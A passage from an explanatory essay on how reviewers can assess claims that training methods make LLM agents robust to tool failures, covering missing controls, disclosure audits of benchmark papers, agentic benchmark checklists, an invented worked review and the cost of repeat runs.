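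These results do not measure robustness to faults, because no model was tested on the same tasks with and without faults. The category scores also give only mixed support for a robustness effect. Xu and colleagues point to ACEBench's "Special" category, which they describe as covering noisy and faulty tool outputs. The 7B model gained 14.2 points there, but the 14B model gained only 1.8, compared with 15.0 on the "Atom" category of simple calls. Neither model improved on long conversations, where recovery from faults would matter most.

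The comparison also lacks a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same simple tasks without the alterations. Such training might have produced much of the improvement by itself.

Xu and colleagues tested every model with the same minimal system prompt, which removes one confound. They argue that using this prompt in training as well ensures that the gains reflect ability and not adaptation to the prompt. But reinforcement learning gave their model practice with this prompt and rewarded it for correctly formatted calls, while the untrained model had no such practice. Xu and colleagues also suspect that the minimal prompt is largely to blame for the 14B model's drop on the Special category, from 68.6% before supervised training to 27.3% after it. Testing all the models with a different, more detailed prompt would show how much of the improvement depends on the training prompt.

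### Claims and controls compared

*NoisyAgent* supports its main claim with the most closely matched comparison to agents trained without faults, and *Bench2Robust* separates robustness from general skill most clearly. All the claims in the table rest on single training runs.

| Claim | Control present | Control missing | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentRobustBench*: ToolRL-DR closes 27% of the gap on unfamiliar runtime errors | same starting model, tested with and without errors | a retrained model with ordinary examples and matched checkpoint selection | the new model beats the public checkpoint, but its gap is about the same as before training |
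| *AgentRobustBench*: training on altered tool labels helps with such labels | equal amounts of data and equal steps | a test with unfamiliar kinds of label | a gain of about 7 points on labels of the same kind |
| Chen, Cai and colleagues: NoisyAgent improves results with and without noise | clean-trained models with equal steps, tested in both conditions | equal computing, and a test of tool faults alone | better scores in both conditions, with about two thirds of the benefit specific to noise |
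| *Bench2Robust*: training improves recovery even without hints | unseen tasks, tested with and without faults, and a second model | the same hints, curriculum and reward without faults | better results under faults without a general gain in skill, from an uncertain cause |
| Xu and colleagues: altered environments make tool use more robust | the same test prompt for all models, and tests of general ability | the same tasks without alterations, and paired tests with and without faults | better tool use on short tasks, with robustness to faults unmeasured |

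## How a reviewer should assess a robustness claim

To assess a claim that a new training method makes agents robust to tool failures, a reviewer can work out exactly what is being claimed, list what else differed between the experimental arms, estimate how much each difference could affect the result, and only then look for controls. This is quicker than going straight to the methods section, where the reviewer will find dozens of details to question, most of which have little effect on the result.

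### From the claim to the control

A complete robustness claim specifies the agent, the faults and their rate, the measure, and the cause. The sentence in the abstract might become: "This checkpoint completes more airline tasks than one trained without faults when 20% of tool calls time out once, because its training included such timeouts." A fair test of the two checkpoints can establish the difference in task completion, but establishing its cause requires a training control. A reviewer need not ask for that expensive training run if the paper only recommends a checkpoint.

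Writing the claim out also shows what the result is compared with. The 27% reduction reported for ToolRL-DR was relative to another team's checkpoint, and that gap was about as large before training.

A reviewer can most easily list the differences in the order of the work: starting model and prompts, training data and length, interruptions, choice of checkpoint, test machines and time limits, and scoring. Many of these details appear only in an appendix or a configuration file. *The Science and Practice of Open and Scalable LLM Evaluations*, a set of NVIDIA slides by Chlebus, adds two questions: whether all samples got equal computing resources, and whether the software scored truncated or empty replies as zero or dropped them.

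Baselines copied from earlier papers need particular care. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier work had tested at least four of their models with the same agent program on only two of their nine benchmarks. They also found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, so tests under the same model name on different dates may involve different models.

The reviewer should also check what the grader reads. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) points out that MedAgentBench, a medical-records benchmark, grades a change to a record from the request the agent sent, without checking the record afterwards. If a fault test made the tool drop the change without returning an error, this kind of grader would still pass the agent.

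Rough arithmetic is often enough to show that a difference between the arms is too small to matter. If 2% of one arm's test episodes crashed, the crashes cannot explain more than two points of its score. If one run lasted 20% longer, a reviewer can estimate what the extra steps added from the slope of its learning curve near the end. The reviewer should also check which arm the difference favors. A time limit that stops only the slower, newly trained agent works against the new method, so removing it would probably strengthen the claim.

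Errors in the benchmark can also be larger than the reported lead. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that the score gaps between neighbouring agents in the top ten of SWE-bench Verified are smaller than the errors in its tests.

Each difference that could be large enough to explain the result needs its own control. Longer training needs a baseline trained for the same length, an outage needs a branch without one, and a new prompt needs a test of both agents with the same prompt. The reviewer also has to check that the control was a serious attempt. The ordinary GRPO run in *Bench2Robust* barely changed the model, so it is little evidence of what ordinary training can achieve.

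### How much papers disclose

This way of reading depends on details that papers often omit. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports that gave nominally the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still could not tell which one to cite.

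They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers on how fully each described its own evaluation. Eight introduced agent benchmarks, and four introduced older static ones, in which a model answers a question or writes a short program. Each paper received 0, 0.5 or 1 for each field that applied to it.

| Field | Main details required | Agent papers | Static papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
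| Harness | agent program, tools, stopping rule and environment image | 0.44 | – |
| Model settings | sampling method and attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | tokens, money or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | counts by category, linked to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the agents or fully specified the environment image, the packaged software in which an agent works. Several gave the image's tag, but a developer can later attach the same tag to a different image. A digest, a code computed from the image's contents, permanently identifies one image.

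Contrary to Moghadasi and Ghaderi's suggestion, the harness field does not lower the agent average. By their own figures, the average would be 0.36 without that field, which does not apply to static benchmarks. Most of the gap between agent and static benchmarks comes from cost and benchmark identity.

A single auditor scored all the papers in one pass, two of them only from the abstract and the code repository's introductory page. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second auditor could reasonably change two or three scores. Moving one agent paper's score by half a point changes the agent average by only about 0.01, so such disagreements would not close a gap of 0.28.

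The choice of papers is a greater limitation. All twelve introduce benchmarks, and none tests whether fault training makes an agent robust. The audit therefore shows that influential papers leave out important details, but it does not show how often robustness papers do.

Every zero in the audit came from an omission, and the auditor found no false statements. A reviewer should ask the authors about a missing detail rather than treat it as evidence of careless work.

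### What existing guidance covers

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, developed the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from a study of 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of problems. The checklist covers whether a task requires the ability it is meant to test, whether the grader detects success, and whether the developers report the benchmark's limits. When they applied it to ten benchmarks, all ten fell short on reporting.

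Several items on the checklist concern tool failures. Developers should keep outside services available, manage rate limits, and stop the evaluation if a service is interrupted. A fault test interrupts services on purpose, so it should stop only for failures that are not on the fault schedule.

The checklist also tells developers to freeze the environment. In OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop computers, changes to live websites broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks and lowered one agent's score on the browser section by 28 points. An agent tested before those changes would have had a large advantage over one tested afterwards.

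The checklist also reports that an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the original TAU-bench airline tasks. If tool faults make an agent give up on every task, it may therefore still score 38%. If the same agent scores 45% with working tools, its robustness gap would appear to be only seven points, although it accomplishes nothing when the tools fail.

The checklist's main text includes tests of statistical significance and appropriate baselines, but not a dated incident log or equal training length.

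Hugging Face's guide *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, Burtenshaw and colleagues, November 2026) rebuilds one scientific task in eight steps, according to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026). Agents have to fit curves to the peaks in graphene spectra and calculate a ratio that indicates defects. A script that only read the peak heights got the right ratio on all eight test spectra, so the developers added a check of the fitted curves.

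The guide also shows why reviewers need trajectories as well as scores. The model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 attempts. Two contained a wrong fit, and in the other 11 the model never produced a results file, which the score alone did not reveal. The guide discusses whether to publish or protect each of five parts of an evaluation: the tasks, environment, grader, trajectories and results. These do not include a log of service failures or the agents' training history.

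*How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, December 2026) recommends that experts in the field write or specify the tasks and that benchmarks report diagnostic results as well as an average. It also covers keeping each task's data separate, securing the environment, and using control submissions to check the grading. Its abstract doesn't mention incident logs or training length.

All three works focus on the test. The ML Reproducibility Checklist, one of the older documents that Moghadasi and Ghaderi compare, does cover training and includes questions about seeds, hardware and the settings researchers tried. But a paper can fully describe two training runs without noting that one had 40 more steps, so the reader still has to compare them.

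### What authors should disclose

A paper on robustness to tool faults should report the following for each arm.

| Disclosure | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|
| Incident log with dates, training steps and affected episodes | whether one arm went through an outage that the other missed |
| Optimiser steps, episodes started and used, tokens and computing hours | which kind of training length differed |
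| Restarts and changes of rules, with their steps | whether both arms trained under the same conditions |
| Rule for choosing the checkpoint, and the number considered | whether one arm had more chances to get a good score |
| Lost and rerun test episodes, with reasons | the range in which the true score could lie |
| Share of episodes graded, with and without faults | whether recorded failures are real |
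| Seeds, and the score of every run | how much results vary by chance |
| Success with and without faults, and the fault schedule | whether the agent became more robust or only more capable |
| Tool calls per episode and retries per failed call | whether the agent recovers from faults or avoids the tool |

An entry in the incident log can be short: "12 March, 14:05 to 17:40, steps 121 to 126: search service down, 1,410 of 1,536 episodes affected, all removed before computing advantages." A statement that no incidents occurred is also useful if the team explains how it would have detected one. Companies can leave out server and supplier names without making the log less useful to a reviewer.

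The harness can collect much of this automatically. Moghadasi and Ghaderi supply patches of about 30 lines that make two open-source harnesses save a record at the end of each run. The record has fields for the date, the image digest, and the numbers of timeouts and environment errors, but none for training.

Some teams already publish similar information. According to Chlebus, NVIDIA has released full evaluation settings with its models since Nemotron 3 Nano. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) has a section on how its developers collected the results and another on the quantities they set out to estimate. In *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, Rogge (2026) describes what broke during a test of six open models.

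### Matching the remedy to the flaw

Reviewers can ask for too much or too little. A new training run is unnecessary if the logs already contain the answer, and rewording the claim is not enough if the scores came from a broken grader.

| Remedy | When it is appropriate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower wording | the results are sound but support a smaller claim | the paper says "tool failures" but tested only brief timeouts |
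| Reanalysis of existing logs | the saved records contain the answer | the authors dropped crashed episodes or did not count retries |
| One new run | one difference in training could explain the result | the baseline stopped 40 steps earlier |
| Rejection | the main claim fails and the authors cannot repair or usefully narrow it | the grader was faulty, and no trajectories or checkpoints survive |

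Reanalysis can change a paper's main result. Liu's replay of saved TAU-bench episodes closed a 13-point gap between two agent programs without running a model. If the logs are not enough but the checkpoints survive, the authors can retest the checkpoints, which requires new episodes but no training.

### A model review

In an invented submission, a team trains two copies of an airline agent, the first for 200 steps. The booking service is down from step 121 to step 126 of the second copy's training, so the team extends that run to step 240. The final test has 200 tasks, with one attempt at each. During the test, 20% of tool calls time out, and a retry always works. The first agent completes 92 tasks (46%) and the second completes 116 (58%). The team concludes that real outages teach agents to withstand tool failures.

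The reviewer first questions the 40 extra steps. Over those steps, the second agent's success on validation tasks with working tools rose from 64% to 70%, according to a graph in the appendix. Its 58% success rate under faults is about 0.83 times that 70%. If this ratio holds, the six-point rise in ordinary skill would account for about five points under faults.

The appendix describes two more differences. Nine of the first agent's test episodes crashed when their containers ran out of memory, and the team counted them as failures. It tested the second agent a week later with more memory and lost no episodes. The team also used the last checkpoint for the first agent, but for the second it chose among five checkpoints, saved between steps 220 and 240, by validation score under faults. It had deleted the earlier checkpoints.

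| Difference | Possible effect on the 12-point lead | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 extra training steps | about 5 points | learning curve in the appendix |
| Nine crashed episodes | about 2 points, at most 4.5 | 92 of 191 is 48.2%, and 101 of 200 is 50.5% |
| Choice of checkpoint | about 2 points | best of five, if their true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 points |
| Chance in the test | about 10 points either way | 95% interval for 200 episodes per agent |
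| Chance in training | unknown | one run per arm |

The first three estimates add up to about nine points, leaving three for the outage. These estimates are rough, and the effects of extra training and checkpoint choice may overlap, but they are large enough to justify asking for more evidence. The review might read as follows.

> The paper compares two airline agents under brief timeouts, which is useful to anyone who trains agents on live services. The agent that trained through a booking outage completes 58% of the tasks and the other completes 46%, but the results do not yet show that the outage caused the improvement. The outage-trained agent also trained for 40 more steps, had more memory during the test, and was tested at the best of its five checkpoints. The detailed appendix made it possible to check the comparison, and rough estimates from it suggest that these differences could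 explain about nine of the twelve points. Please test the last checkpoint of each agent on the same tasks, with and without faults, using the same memory limit and alternating between the agents. Please also report from the existing logs how often each agent calls its tools and how often it retries after a timeout. The claim about the outage also needs one new training run, which should continue the other agent's training from step 200 to step 240 with working tools and test its last checkpoint in the same way. If that agent then scores close to the outage-trained agent, the extra training is enough to explain most of the lead. If it remains about ten points behind, the outage becomes a more plausible cause, but variation between training runs could still explain the gap. The title and abstract should refer to brief timeouts, since the test includes no lasting outages or silent faults. I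 recommend major revision. If the new run is not possible, the paper should drop the claim about the outage and present its results as a comparison of two checkpoints.

The reviewer states in advance which results would count for and against the outage as the cause of the gain. If the team had deleted every checkpoint and still insisted on that explanation, the reviewer should recommend rejection, because the team could not retest the agents or continue the first run.

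### When a run is too expensive to repeat

Authors may object that a large training run took weeks on thousands of processors and that nobody will pay for another. This objection is reasonable. Detecting a 1.5-point effect of an outage took as many as 352 runs in the earlier factorial example. If reviewers always demanded repeated runs, only the richest companies could publish on the subject.

The objection is much weaker for tests. Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 episodes for about $40,000, or $1.84 per episode. At that rate, it would cost about $5,900 to run two agents on 200 tasks, four times with faults and four times without, for a total of 3,200 episodes. Long tasks and expensive models cost more, but a fair test is usually still affordable for a team that can pay for a large training run.

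A team can also investigate the cause with less compute. Continuing the first agent for 40 steps takes a fifth of the compute used in its original run. The team can also train a small model several times with and without a simulated outage. Or it can limit its claim to the checkpoints it has, which takes no additional compute.

Small replicas fail as tests of a large agent when the effect depends on model size. In Wu and colleagues' TravelPlanner experiments, ARPO beat GRPO by seven points with the smallest model but did slightly worse than GRPO with a larger one. A small replica can therefore show that outages can improve an agent, but not that an outage improved the large agent in the paper under review.

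Branching requires a checkpoint from before the event. If the suspected cause was present from the first step, as when an agent always trains with faults, a branch free of that cause has to start at the beginning and takes as much compute as a full run.

A narrower claim doesn't help readers who need to know the cause. If the claim about outages was the paper's only contribution, the paper may not be worth publishing without it.

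When a company keeps its model private, outside researchers cannot branch the training run, and if the company replaces the model, they cannot retest the same agent. The reviewer then has to rely on the records the company releases. If those records show that the arms differed in length as well as faults, the paper should say that the cause is unknown, even if another run would cost too much.
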